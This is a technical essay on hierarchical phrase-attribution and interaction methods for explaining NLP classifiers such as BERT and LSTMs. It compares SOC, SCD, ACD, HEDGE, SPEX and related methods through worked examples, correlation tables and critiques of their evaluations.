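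The claim that CD and SCD lack implementation invariance is correct. An earlier example showed that applying ReLU twice changes a CD score, and it can also change an SCD score. Suppose the phrase adds 1 to a unit's input, and the sampled contexts add −2 or 0 equally often. The phrase's SCD score is 0.5 after one ReLU and 0.25 after two, although the second ReLU doesn't change the network's output.

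Other rows of the survey's table also seem too harsh. The table lists SHAP, which uses Shapley values, as failing sensitivity, linearity and symmetry. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, state the standard result that the Shapley value is the only way to divide a total that satisfies efficiency (the game theorists' name for completeness), symmetry and linearity and gives zero to players who contribute nothing. Tsang and colleagues also give the Shapley Taylor index crosses for linearity and symmetry, though they write in the survey's text that it keeps all the properties of Shapley values when each input is either present or absent. They may have wanted proofs for continuous inputs, or may have counted an axiom as failed when a method's inventors had not discussed it. Either way, a cross is weak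 evidence that a method breaks the axiom.

### Whether a tree needs completeness

Failing completeness is the most serious criticism of SOC because the failure is easy to see. For the input "not interesting", SOC gave "interesting" +1.45 and "not" −0.43, which add up to +1.02, but the model's output for the two words is −1.6. A reader who saw only the coloured words would expect a positive prediction.

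SOC still scores the whole input correctly, because it gives the root $s(x) - s(\text{padding})$, or −1.6. The surplus is the difference of −2.62 between the root's score and the sum of the word scores.

This difference is what the tree is for. If the word scores have to add up to $s(x) - s(x')$, and the root has that same score, then

$$\sum_i \phi(x_i, x) = s(x) - s(x') = \phi(x, x).$$

Non-additivity rules out this equality for the whole sentence. Completeness at the leaves would restrict which interactions a hierarchical explanation can show. In a two-word input, it would force the surplus to zero. In a longer tree, it would force the surpluses to sum to zero, so a strong negation at one join would need a positive interaction elsewhere to balance it, even if the model had no such interaction.

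ArchAttribute also lacks completeness at the leaves. Its scores of −0.4 and +2.0 add up to +1.6, which is further from −1.6 than SOC's total. Tsang and colleagues prove completeness only for the merged groups, which must include every interaction in the model. Here "not" and "interesting" interact, so they form one group, and its single score of −1.6 is trivially complete. In a real network nearly every pair of words probably interacts a little, so the proof might apply only to the whole sentence as one group. To keep their figures readable, Tsang and colleagues kept only the three strongest pairs in each sentence, so the scores they displayed need not add up exactly.

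Input occlusion is complete on the same merged groups, as they prove in an appendix. Yet it gives "interesting" a score of −1.2 after "not" and reverses the sign of the surplus. So this form of completeness does not ensure that the scores inside a group make sense.

SOC can fail even this weaker test. Suppose that "truly" has no effect and does not interact with "interesting", so the two words form separate groups. ArchAttribute and occlusion both give "truly" 0 and "interesting" +2.0, which satisfies completeness. If the language model replaces "truly" with "not" in a tenth of the samples, SOC gives "interesting" only +1.68. The merged groups describe interactions among the words of this input. A drawback of averaging over other sentences is that SOC also responds to interactions with words that are not in the input.

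Leaf scores and surpluses always add up to the root, so a tree accounts for the whole output as long as the root is correct. SOC, occlusion and ArchAttribute all give a correct root. Completeness at the leaves matters when someone shows the words without the rest of the tree, or needs to divide responsibility for a prediction among single words. Shapley values suit that purpose better.

For images, *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) weakens completeness to "approximate completeness", under which the scores may add up to less than the change in output. It also requires that no score is negative, that a group never scores less than one of its parts, and that two separate groups score at least as much together as the sum of their scores. These three requirements may suit maps of the pixels that support a label, but they rule out effects that phrase scores are meant to show. The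 phrase "not interesting" breaks all three, because its score is negative and lower than both the score of "interesting" and the sum of its words' scores.

### Interaction indices that are complete

Completeness and interactions are compatible if interactions have scores of their own. The Shapley Taylor index does this up to a maximum group size. When the maximum is two, each word gets the effect it has alone, and each pair gets an average of its interaction in different contexts. The earlier numbers for "not very interesting", where the whole phrase scores −1.2, give these results:

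| Group | Shapley Taylor score |
|---|---|
| not | −0.4 |
| very | 0 |
| interesting | +2.0 |
| not, very | −0.067 |
| not, interesting | −3.267 |
| very, interesting | +0.533 |

Apart from rounding, the six scores add up to −1.2. With no third word present, the interactions of the pairs are 0, −3.2 and +0.6, which leaves −0.2 unexplained. This −0.2 is an interaction among all three words. The index has no entry for it, so each pair's score includes a third of it. Shapley values divide the interactions of pairs among words in the same way, so the index removes this problem for pairs but still has it for three words.

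Integrated Hessians, another complete method, applies Integrated Gradients to its own results. Integrated Gradients first gives each input a score, and a second application divides that score among all the inputs. For two different inputs the formula is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 s(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x'))}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta.$$

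The second derivative measures how much the effect of one input depends on the other. Take $s = x_1x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives each input 0.5. Integrated Hessians moves 0.25 of each score to the interaction, so the pair gets 0.5 in total and each input keeps 0.25, although neither has any effect without the other. Tsang and colleagues criticize this in their survey, describing the term an input keeps as more like a residual than its own effect. The method also needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a network that uses only ReLU. Its inventors replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation, but Mehrotra and colleagues found that this approximation produced noisy interactions in image models.

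The larger obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact Shapley Taylor index needs the model's output for every subset of the words, which takes more than a million runs for a 20-word sentence. Sampling reduces the number of runs, but the number of groups still grows quickly. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five.

### Interaction scores for large language models

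*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing all the groups by assuming that only a few interactions are large. Its example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX identifies the double negative as an interaction between the two words.

SPEX masks different sets of words and describes the class score with a Fourier transform,

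$$f(m) = \sum_k (-1)^{\langle m, k \rangle} F(k),$$

where $m$ records which words are present and each $k$ is a group. The term for a group changes sign whenever one of its words appears or disappears. For "not interesting", the coefficient $F$ of the pair is −0.8, a quarter of the surplus. In a longer sentence, a pair's coefficient is a quarter of its average interaction over all masked versions of the other words.

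SPEX finds the large coefficients using methods from error-correcting codes, which protect messages sent over noisy lines. Its masks are chosen so that each measurement is a sum of many coefficients. Because few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient, and the pattern of its signs under further masks identifies the group. SPEX handles about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. Kang and colleagues test it by predicting the model's output for 10,000 random maskings of each text, and report improvements of up to about 20% over single-word methods. This test is more demanding than completeness, which compares only the complete text with the empty one.

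SPEX still needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs and groups of up to five. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many because it exploits a regularity: when a group of words has a strong interaction, the smaller groups made by leaving out one word usually do too. This held for more than 80% of the smaller groups in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. Boosted decision trees learn this pattern easily, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the language model's output on masked texts, then extracts the interactions from the trees. On film reviews of 256 to 512 words, it predicted the output of a small BERT model better than a linear model of single words did, and about 200 coefficients were enough to preserve that accuracy.

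Two papers from 2026 support the assumption that few interactions matter. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions reproduced a language model's output on all masked versions of an input with very little error. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* reports a similar concentration in samples of 20 prompts. Its theoretical argument assumes that no interaction involves more than a certain number of inputs. This limit is plausible for sentiment but harder to accept for a long argument in which every step matters.

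A proxy model's interactions only approximate those of the original model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) estimates the difference and adds it back. On 54 datasets, this method, ProxySHAP, had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the best earlier regression method. The correction becomes unreliable for larger groups, because its variance can grow with $n^{k-1}$ for $n$ inputs and groups of size $k$. For groups of three in a 40-word review, $n^{k-1}$ is 1,600, and the correction needs many more masked texts than that. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs.

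They also list the axioms, taken from Fujimoto and colleagues, that define the family of indices they estimate. The list includes linearity and symmetry but not completeness. The family includes the Shapley interaction index, another method with crosses for linearity and symmetry in the survey's table.

None of these methods is designed for context independence. In the Fourier transform of "not interesting", the coefficient of "interesting" reflects an average effect of +0.4, from +2.0 without "not" and −1.2 with it. The averages are taken over masked versions of one text, so the same word can get a different score in another text. The groups of interacting words can also overlap or skip words, so the strongest interactions do not by themselves form a tree of phrases.

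## How the tree of phrases is built

A 19-word sentence contains 190 runs of one or more adjacent words, and a rule such as SOC can score each of them. A tree with two branches at each join contains only 37 of these runs. The choice of which runs to include matters because the reader sees only the surpluses at the joins in the tree.

### A tree taken from grammar

SST-2 supplies a parse tree for every sentence, and Jin and colleagues scored the phrases at its nodes. In one review that BERT classified as negative, the phrase "a breath of fresh air" still scores as positive. In another, SOC and SCD capture the contrast that "but" introduces, while CD and GradSHAP miss it. A fixed tree makes the methods easier to compare because they all score the same phrases, which people have already labelled.

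The drawback is that the parse tree reflects the sentence's grammar, regardless of how the classifier processes the sentence. In a review containing "a waste of good performance", grammar joins "good" to "performance" first and then adds "of". Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, found that "waste of good" was the most important phrase for a classifier that called the review negative. No node of the parse tree would show this phrase, because it is not a grammatical unit.

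### Growing phrases one word at a time

ACD builds its tree from the classifier's phrase scores. The clustering procedure of Singh and colleagues works from the bottom up:

1. Score every word and put the words in a queue.
2. Take the strongest group from the queue, with any others close to it in strength, and add them to the tree.
3. Extend each of these groups by one adjacent word.
4. Put the extended groups in the queue, ranked by their gain, which is the new score minus the score of the group before it grew.
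5. Repeat from step 2 until the tree covers all the words.

For text, a setting of 90 determines which groups count as close. Singh and colleagues describe it as a percentage of the top score in one place and as a percentile in another. The example below uses the percentage, so a group's score must be at least 90% of the top score, ignoring signs. It treats "not very good" as a complete review and reuses the invented scores from the first example tree.

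| Pass | Queue | Added to the tree | Gain of the extended group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good +1.3, not −0.7, very +0.2 | good | very good: 2.1 − 1.3 = +0.8 |
| 2 | very good +0.8, not −0.7, very +0.2 | very good | not very good: −1.6 − 2.1 = −3.7 |
| 3 | not very good −3.7, not −0.7, very +0.2 | not very good | none |

In the second pass, the absolute score of "not" is just below the threshold of 0.72. With a score of −0.75, "not" would have entered the tree in that pass, and the algorithm would also have tried "not very". The queue ranks scores by absolute value. If it ranked signed scores for the class "positive", the negation would come last, even though it has the strongest effect in the sentence.

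Unlike the surplus, the gain includes the added word's own score. "Very" adds 0.8 to "good" but scores 0.2 by itself, so the surplus is 0.6. Suppose a review contains "funny moving", and each word adds 1.5 without affecting the other. The gain is then 1.5 and the surplus is zero, yet ACD would form this phrase before "very good". A phrase in an ACD tree may therefore contain no interaction between its words.

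Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, avoid this problem. They also merge neighbours from the bottom up, but they choose pairs whose interaction is large compared with the interactions on either side. They measure a phrase's interaction by computing the Shapley value of the whole phrase as a single player, then subtracting each word's value with the phrase's other words removed. For "not interesting" with no other words, this gives −1.6 + 0.4 − 2.0 = −3.2, the true surplus. In a longer sentence, each value is an average over subsets of the remaining words, so it still depends on the context. One of their examples is "he is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" together mean a novice.

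Growing a group one word at a time can find a large interaction only if the smaller groups along the way also show a gain. In the earlier example of "raining cats and dogs", only the complete idiom raised the score, so every shorter piece has a gain of zero and can't guide the search towards the idiom. Such cases may be uncommon, because Butler and colleagues found that strong interactions usually contain strong smaller ones, which bottom-up clustering needs.

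The clustering accepts any phrase score, so it can use SOC or SCD instead of CD. The choice of score affects how stable the tree is. Singh and colleagues slightly altered images of handwritten digits so that a network misclassified them, then compared the order in which pixels joined the tree before and after. Across five ways of altering the images, the correlation between the two orders was 0.59 to 0.76 when the clustering used CD scores and 0.13 to 0.26 when it used occlusion scores. They did not run this test on text.

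### User studies of ACD

Singh and colleagues tested their trees on eleven graduate students at their own university, all of whom had taken a machine learning class. The students saw explanations from ACD, CD, Integrated Gradients and occlusion for film reviews, handwritten digits and photographs.

In one task, the students had to pick the more accurate of two models. The researchers had made the weaker model by shuffling some of the stronger one's weights. For film reviews, they shuffled a quarter of the weights, which lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. Each question used two examples, one that only the first model classified correctly and one that only the second did, so the students could not identify the better model by counting correct predictions. Each student made 36 comparisons.

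On film reviews, only ACD and CD did better than guessing. ACD's lead over Integrated Gradients and occlusion was statistically significant, but its lead over CD was not, so the benefit may have come from the CD scores rather than the tree. On photographs, only ACD did better than guessing, and its lead over the other methods had p-values between 0.07 and 0.15. On digits, ACD did about as well as the others.

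In the other task, students ranked the four explanations of a prediction by how much each made them trust the model. Each student did this nine times. ACD ranked above every other method on film reviews and photographs (p < 0.005), but on digits it significantly beat only occlusion. All the predictions were correct and came from the stronger model, so the experiment cannot show whether a tree helps people distrust a wrong prediction or just makes any prediction seem more trustworthy.

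### Extracting patterns from TACRED

Jin and colleagues had no predefined tree for the relation classifier trained on TACRED, so they ran ACD's clustering with their own scores. They kept the phrases that scored above a threshold for the predicted relation. The clustering extracted the sibling pattern mentioned earlier, "a sister" followed by a person's name, when it used SCD scores but not when it used CD scores on the same sentence.

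A scoring error does more damage when the scores determine the tree than when the parse tree is fixed. If context inflates the score of an irrelevant word, the clustering starts from that word and moves on to its neighbours, so the useful phrase may never appear. This could explain CD's failure, although one sentence is not enough to show that it does.

SOC produced similar patterns, including "a [NUMBER] man" for age and "tribal member from [COUNTRY]" for origin. The clustering finds such phrases without scoring every run of words in the sentence. However, Jin and colleagues explained only sentences that contained a relation and that the model had classified correctly, so a phrase that often led to errors would be missing from the list or would look like a reliable rule.

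### Splitting at the weakest interaction

HEDGE, the method of Chen, Zheng and Ji, starts with the whole sentence and divides it step by step. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the current set of text spans, the next cut solves

$$\min_{q \in \mathcal{P}}\ \min_{j}\ \phi(q_{\le j},\, q_{>j} \mid \mathcal{P}).$$

The inner minimum gives the point $j$ at which the two parts of a span $q$ interact least, and the outer minimum gives the span to cut. Here $\phi$ is an interaction score, although elsewhere it denotes a phrase score. It averages the marginal interaction of the two parts over the cases where neighbouring spans are present or replaced by padding. Limiting the calculation to neighbours keeps the number of model runs manageable.

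As an example with invented numbers, suppose the interactions at the four possible cuts in "a waste of good performance" are 0.02 after "a", 0.30 after "waste", 0.35 after "of" and 0.05 after "good". The first cut removes "a". If the other values stay about the same, the second removes "performance" and leaves "waste of good", which is the phrase HEDGE found.

The method also shows how two models differ on the same sentence. In a positive review containing the words "never fails", HEDGE's tree for BERT shows an interaction between the two words, and BERT classifies the review correctly. The tree for an LSTM doesn't show this interaction, and the LSTM makes the wrong prediction. A parse tree would have the same shape for both models, so only the scores could show the difference.

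Chen, Zheng and Ji argue that top-down splitting is more accurate than bottom-up merging, because merging starts with many small pieces, which makes the interaction estimates less accurate, and early errors carry over into later steps. When they built the tree for "a waste of good performance" from the bottom up, "waste" and "good" were joined only at the top. But early errors persist in a top-down tree too, because words separated by a wrong first cut stay apart at every lower level.

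Another problem is that the formula minimises the signed interaction, so it treats a strongly negative interaction as weaker than none. In the earlier example of "bad awful", the second word added little to the first, and the surplus for the class "negative" was −1.2. Taken literally, the formula would separate these two words before separating two words that did not affect each other.

HEDGE then scores each span by giving the model that span alone, so the surrounding context affects only where HEDGE splits the text. The score is the output for the predicted class minus the highest output for any other class. This method is close to Direct Feed and has the same weakness with isolated fragments.

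### Phrases with gaps

All the trees so far contain only runs of adjacent words. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, call this restriction the connecting rule and object to it for two reasons. First, attention in a transformer relates every position to every other, so nothing in the model favours neighbouring words. Second, important combinations are often far apart. In "the band's courage in the face of official repression is inspiring", the words "courage" and "is inspiring" belong together, but a tree of adjacent words can only join them in a phrase that also includes "repression". The problem is greater in tasks that compare two sentences, where the decisive words may be "has a" in one sentence and "available" in the other.

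Their method can merge any two groups of words. To choose a pair, it measures how much removing one group changes the score of the other:

$$\phi_{ij} = |A(g_i) - A^{-g_j}(g_i)| + |A(g_j) - A^{-g_i}(g_j)|.$$

Here $A(g_i)$ is the score of group $g_i$ under an ordinary attribution method, and $A^{-g_j}(g_i)$ is its score with $g_j$ removed. With occlusion as the attribution method, each word's score in "not interesting" changes by 3.2 when the other word is removed, so the total is 6.4, twice the size of the surplus. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, shows that removing words one group at a time in this way reproduces the kind of interaction that HEDGE measures. Taking absolute values removes HEDGE's problem with signs.

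Ju and colleagues present this as a way to turn ordinary attribution methods into hierarchical ones, and apply it to leave-one-out and LIME. But it would not work with a context-independent score. If "interesting" has the same score in every sentence, removing "not" does not change that score, and every pair has an interaction of zero. The method detects interactions through the context dependence that Jin and colleagues wanted to remove. A user could still build the tree with occlusion and colour it with context-independent scores, but SOC would need a language model that can fill the gaps inside a group.

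In tests by Ju and colleagues, merging distant groups of words identified influential words better than merging only neighbouring groups. The result is harder to read because a group with gaps does not fit into a tree drawn above the sentence, so they show one new group per row. They did not test whether people understand these displays, since they considered a reliable study too large for them to run.

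Allowing gaps also increases the number of candidates. A 19-word sentence has 171 pairs of words but only 18 adjacent ones. By their count, building the complete tree takes 324 interaction scores, each needing about three model runs with leave-one-out, though storing earlier outputs avoids about half of those runs.

*PE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers a faster method, Poincaré Explanation. It trains two matrices that map BERT's word vectors into a hyperbolic space, a curved space in which tree-like structures fit naturally. One matrix places texts near a point that represents their label, and the other makes distances between words match their distances in a grammatical tree. Each pair of words gets a weight that combines these positions with a leave-one-out score. The algorithm sorts the pairs and joins those with the lowest weights first, much like building a minimum spanning tree,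 the network that connects a set of points with the lowest total weight. The number of steps grows with $n^2 \log n$ for $n$ words, compared with $n^3$ for the earlier methods. On Yelp reviews, building a tree took 2.2 seconds on average, against 16.2 and 20.4 seconds for the two versions of Ju's method and 70.3 for HEDGE.

Part of this tree's shape no longer comes from the classifier's predictions. For the question "What is the temperature at the center of the earth?", the method groups "center" with "temperature" and "earth" when grammar has a weight of 0.5, but leaves "center" out when that weight is zero. Chen, Li and colleagues take the first grouping as a sign that grammar makes the explanation more convincing. It may well convince readers more, but the classifier was the same in both cases. They also cite Jin and colleagues' correlations as evidence that grammar helps build trees,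 but those correlations compare scoring methods on the same phrases, so they cannot show that one tree is better than another.

### Trees for generated text

A model that writes summaries or answers questions has no fixed classes, so HEDGE cannot measure how far a phrase is from a class boundary. The model's inputs may also be hundreds of words long. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MExGen, a method designed for such models. MExGen first turns the output into a number. If the model's probabilities are available, this can be the average log-probability of the original output. Otherwise, it can be the similarity between the original output and what the model writes when the input is changed.

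MExGen uses a parser to divide the input into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. It scores the larger units first and divides only those that seem important or that the user selects. For a text of 30 sentences with 20 words each, leave-one-out needs 30 altered inputs to score the sentences. If two sentences are then divided into words, there are 28 sentences and 40 words to score, which takes 68 more altered inputs. The total is 98, compared with 600 for scoring every word.

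The saving can cause the method to overlook redundant information. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either one may leave the summary unchanged, so leave-one-out gives both a low score and the method divides neither. The units again come from grammar, so a combination of words from different sentences has no node of its own. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) describes SyntaxShap, which also uses a sentence's grammatical structure to decide which groups of words its Shapley calculation can include.

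*CafGa* (2025) leaves the grouping to the user and reports how faithful the resulting explanation is to the model. This suits someone who wants to know about a particular phrase, but they have to suspect the combination in advance. Kang and colleagues' search can find unexpected combinations, but it builds no tree, so it does not show how smaller phrases combine into larger ones.

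## What the tests on LSTM and BERT models show

Jin and colleagues compared the methods by word ρ, the correlation with a linear model's coefficients, and phrase ρ, the correlation with human sentiment labels. They also asked people which explanations made them trust a model more. SOC and SCD did best overall, but their lead varied greatly with the network and dataset.

### How the comparison worked

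Jin and colleagues explained an LSTM and a BERT classifier for each of the three datasets. They ran SOC and SCD with $N = 10$ and $K = 20$, a compromise between quality and running time. For Yelp, they used a random sample of 500 short reviews.

For word ρ, they paired the score of each word with its weight in the linear model and took the Pearson correlation:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (\phi_i - \bar\phi)(w_i - \bar w)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\phi_i - \bar\phi)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i - \bar w)^2}}.$$

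Here $\phi_i$ is a word's score, $w_i$ is its weight, and the bars mark averages. A value of 1 means the scores rise in a straight line with the weights, and 0 means the two have no linear relation. Phrase ρ uses the same formula but replaces the weights with SST-2's human labels, and it covers the phrases at the nodes of each parse tree. Yelp and TACRED have no such labels, so they have only a word ρ.

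The surpluses in a tree can be wrong even when ρ is high. For example, Direct Feed adds the score of the empty input to every phrase score, which distorts every surplus but leaves ρ unchanged.

### Results on SST-2

In this table, "Statistic" is the variant that takes its contexts from training sentences instead of a language model.

| Method | Word ρ, BERT | Phrase ρ, BERT | Word ρ, LSTM | Phrase ρ, LSTM |
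|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input occlusion | 0.223 | 0.408 | 0.649 | 0.490 |
| Direct Feed | 0.201 | 0.489 | 0.680 | 0.559 |
| GradSHAP | 0.507 | 0.599 | 0.702 | 0.540 |
| CD | 0.233 | 0.307 | 0.623 | 0.473 |
| ACD | 0.305 | 0.370 | 0.250 | 0.186 |
| Statistic | 0.522 | 0.474 | 0.727 | 0.496 |
| SCD | 0.548 | 0.602 | 0.715 | 0.566 |
| SOC | 0.627 | 0.663 | 0.723 | 0.565 |

SOC clearly leads on BERT. Its scores account for 44% of the variation in the labels (the square of the correlation), compared with 36% for SCD and 9% for CD. SCD is a modified version of CD, so the rise in correlation from 0.307 for CD to 0.602 for SCD is the most direct evidence that sampling helps. However, part of that rise may be due to a poor adaptation of CD to BERT, since CD's original rules cover only LSTMs.

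GradSHAP's phrase ρ is 0.599, almost the same as SCD's, even though GradSHAP is additive and a tree built from it therefore shows no negation.

Integrated Gradients, another additive method, came just as close to SCD in tests by Tsang and colleagues, probably because most phrases in film reviews are nearly additive. SOC's lead of 0.064 over GradSHAP may therefore reflect a larger difference on the few phrases whose words interact, but the overall correlation cannot show this.

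On the LSTM, SCD and SOC are level, and Direct Feed is just behind with a correlation of 0.559. If each of the 2,210 test sentences had a tree of 37 nodes, there would be about 82,000 nodes, and if those nodes were independent, a correlation near 0.56 would have a standard error of roughly 0.002. The nodes overlap, so the real error is larger, and retraining the LSTM from a different random start would add more variation. Jin and colleagues give no margins of error. It seems sensible to treat the three methods as tied here, even though Direct Feed takes far less compute. The test with inverted labels does separate them on LSTMs, because only Direct Feed gave misleading results.

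BERT makes fewer mistakes on film reviews than the LSTM, so its treatment of phrases should be closer to human judgement, and a good explanation method should give a higher phrase ρ for BERT. Phrase ρ rises from the LSTM to BERT by 0.10 for SOC, 0.06 for GradSHAP and 0.04 for SCD. It falls by 0.17 for CD, 0.08 for occlusion and 0.07 for Direct Feed, which suggests that these three methods work less well on the deeper network. It also rises for ACD, but from a very low value.

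### Results on Yelp and TACRED

| Method | Yelp, BERT | Yelp, LSTM | TACRED, BERT | TACRED, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input occlusion | 0.378 | 0.694 | 0.765 | 0.576 |
| Direct Feed | 0.388 | 0.791 | 0.199 | 0.577 |
| GradSHAP | 0.579 | 0.739 | 0.297 | 0.665 |
| CD | 0.265 | 0.745 | 0.005 | 0.651 |
| ACD | 0.301 | 0.502 | 0.203 | 0.029 |
| Statistic | 0.729 | 0.909 | 0.532 | 0.766 |
| SCD | 0.718 | 0.779 | 0.798 | 0.682 |
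| SOC | 0.697 | 0.768 | 0.798 | 0.735 |

These comparisons all use word ρ. On the Yelp LSTM, Direct Feed beats both SOC and SCD, and CD is close behind those two. SOC and SCD are worth the extra computation mainly on BERT, where CD and Direct Feed do badly on all three datasets.

The TACRED result for BERT is evidence against the view that context dependence explains CD's failures. Occlusion depends on context more than CD does, yet its correlation is 0.765, close to SOC's, while CD's is only 0.005. Something else must have gone wrong with CD here, perhaps because its small errors build up over twelve layers.

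Occlusion probably does well on TACRED because words like "engineer" or "sister" indicate the same relation in most sentences, whereas one word in a film review can turn "interesting" into criticism. If a word's effect rarely changes sign, a score that depends on context does little harm. Testing only correctly classified sentences also removes many of the cases where the context outweighs the word.

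Statistic has the highest word ρ in four of the six comparisons, including 0.909 on the Yelp LSTM. It averages a word's effect over training sentences, and the linear model presumably learned its weights from the same sentences, so both reflect the peculiarities of that data. Still, the result shows that estimating the importance of single words doesn't require a language model when the corpus contains enough examples of them.

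### The number of samples and the size of the window

Jin and colleagues also varied $K$ and $N$ on SST-2 for both networks. Both correlations rise as $K$ grows, while increasing $N$ raises them at first and then has little further effect.

The effect of $K$ follows from the arithmetic of averages. Let $V$ be the variance across phrases of the scores that unlimited sampling would give, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance that a single sampled context adds. Averaging over $K$ contexts reduces the added variance to $\sigma^2/K$, and the expected correlation is about

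$$\rho_K = \rho_\infty \sqrt{\frac{V}{V + \sigma^2/K}}.$$

As an invented example, suppose unlimited sampling would give a correlation of 0.70, and a single sampled context adds four times as much variance as there is between phrases. One sample then gives a correlation of 0.31, five give 0.52, twenty give 0.64 and a hundred give 0.69. Going from 20 to 100 takes five times as many samples and raises the correlation by 0.05. Real curves may flatten sooner or later, but they should have the same shape. The rise with the number of samples, $K$, shows that sampling noise shrinks, and any method that averages random samples would show the same rise.

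The effect of $N$ is more relevant to context independence, since a wider window replaces more of the original sentence. Jin and colleagues take the levelling off as support for their assumption that words rarely interact with distant ones. Part of it has a simpler explanation, because SST-2 sentences are short and a larger $N$ changes nothing once the window covers the whole sentence. Texts of several hundred words would test the assumption much better.

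### What the correlations reward

The linear model gives each word the same weight in every sentence, so word ρ favours methods whose scores do not vary with the sentence. Context lowers the correlation in the same way as sampling noise. Write $V$ for the variance of the words' average scores and $U$ for the variance that context adds around those averages. If $\rho_{\text{avg}}$ is the correlation for the averages, with common words counted as often as they occur, then

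$$\rho = \rho_{\text{avg}} \sqrt{\frac{V}{V + U}}.$$

Variation in $U$ enlarges the denominator of the Pearson formula but cannot contribute to the numerator, because $U$ is compared with a fixed weight. If a quarter of the total variance comes from context, a correlation of 0.70 falls to 0.61, even if the method perfectly measures each word's effect in its own sentence. Occlusion's negative score for "interesting" after "not" therefore counts as an error under word ρ.

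Phrase ρ has the same bias, because SST-2 gives each phrase a single label regardless of the sentence it appears in. For example, "interesting" is labeled positive even in "not interesting".

The correlations that Jin and colleagues got after averaging each phrase's scores give a rough estimate of how much this matters. For phrases on BERT, the formula implies that context accounts for 33% of the variance of CD's scores, 13% for occlusion and 2% for SOC. After averaging, the correlation is 0.376 for CD and 0.437 for occlusion, still far below SOC's 0.671. The bias therefore seems to explain only part of SOC's lead on BERT, though averaging doesn't change the scores of phrases that occur only once.

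For single words on the LSTM, the picture is different:

| Method | Word ρ | Word ρ after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Input occlusion | 0.649 | 0.715 |
| CD | 0.623 | 0.696 |
| ACD | 0.250 | 0.321 |
| GradSHAP | 0.702 | 0.736 |
| SCD | 0.715 | 0.735 |
| SOC | 0.723 | 0.743 |

SOC's lead over occlusion shrinks from 0.074 to 0.028, and GradSHAP now matches SCD. Part of the change comes from the evaluation code, which gives common words less weight after averaging. Still, most of SOC's advantage on these words seems to have come from including less context in its scores, which improves results on this measure.

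None of this is a flaw if the user wants context-free scores. The argument from the surplus gives a reason to want them at the nodes of a tree, and word ρ then measures a useful property. But the correlations are not independent evidence that the property is desirable.

The two correlations also don't check whether the scores are faithful to the network. Using the linear model's own weights as scores would give a word ρ of 1 for any network, and using the human labels would give a phrase ρ of 1, although neither contains any information about the classifier. This matters most when the classifier is wrong. In an example from Chen, Zheng and Ji, an LSTM classified a negative review as positive, and their method HEDGE traced the error to "bravura exercise", which made "in emptiness" count as praise. A person would be unlikely to label "bravura exercise in emptiness" as positive, so HEDGE's score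 for this phrase would lower its phrase ρ even if the score described the LSTM correctly.

Because the LSTM is 82% accurate, even a perfectly faithful method could not reach a phrase ρ of 1, and nobody knows what value it would reach. A correlation as low as CD's 0.307 on BERT is a bad sign, since BERT classifies 92% of the reviews correctly, but we cannot conclude that a method scoring 0.66 is more faithful than one scoring 0.60.

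### Which explanations people trusted

Jin and colleagues also repeated the trust ranking that Singh and colleagues had used for ACD, again with four explanations per prediction. The top-ranked explanation got 4 points and the lowest-ranked got 1.

For BERT's predictions on SST-2, the test compared SOC, SCD, ACD and GradSHAP, all drawn on the same parse tree. SOC ranked significantly above ACD ($p < 0.05$) and GradSHAP ($p < 0.001$). For the LSTM's predictions on TACRED, the test compared SOC, SCD, CD and Direct Feed. SCD ranked first, significantly above CD and Direct Feed ($p < 10^{-6}$).

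On BERT, GradSHAP's phrase ρ was far better than ACD's, 0.599 against 0.370. If people cared only about overall agreement with their own judgement, GradSHAP should have been harder to beat than ACD. Perhaps they noticed that GradSHAP's trees show no effect for negations and contrasts, an omission that barely affects a correlation over all phrases. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because a smaller p-value does not prove a larger difference.

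On TACRED, the clustering procedure built each tree from the method's own scores, so the explanations differed in their trees as well as their scores. Strange groupings may have lowered people's rankings of CD and Direct Feed as much as the scores did. Like the ACD study, the TACRED ranking is limited because it used only correct predictions.

Jin and colleagues do not report how many people took part or how many predictions each person saw. A simple sign test needs at least 20 comparisons to reach a p-value below one in a million, even if every comparison favours the same method, so each person probably gave many rankings. If the analysis treated one person's repeated rankings as independent, the p-values are too small.

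### Archipelago on BERT

Other groups have since compared hierarchical and group-based methods, though most left out SOC, SCD or both. Tsang and colleagues included both when they tested ArchAttribute, which scores a phrase surrounded by underscores. On their BERT model, ArchAttribute had a word ρ of 0.809 and a phrase ρ of 0.836, about 0.04 above SOC on each, while occlusion had 0.427 and 0.639.

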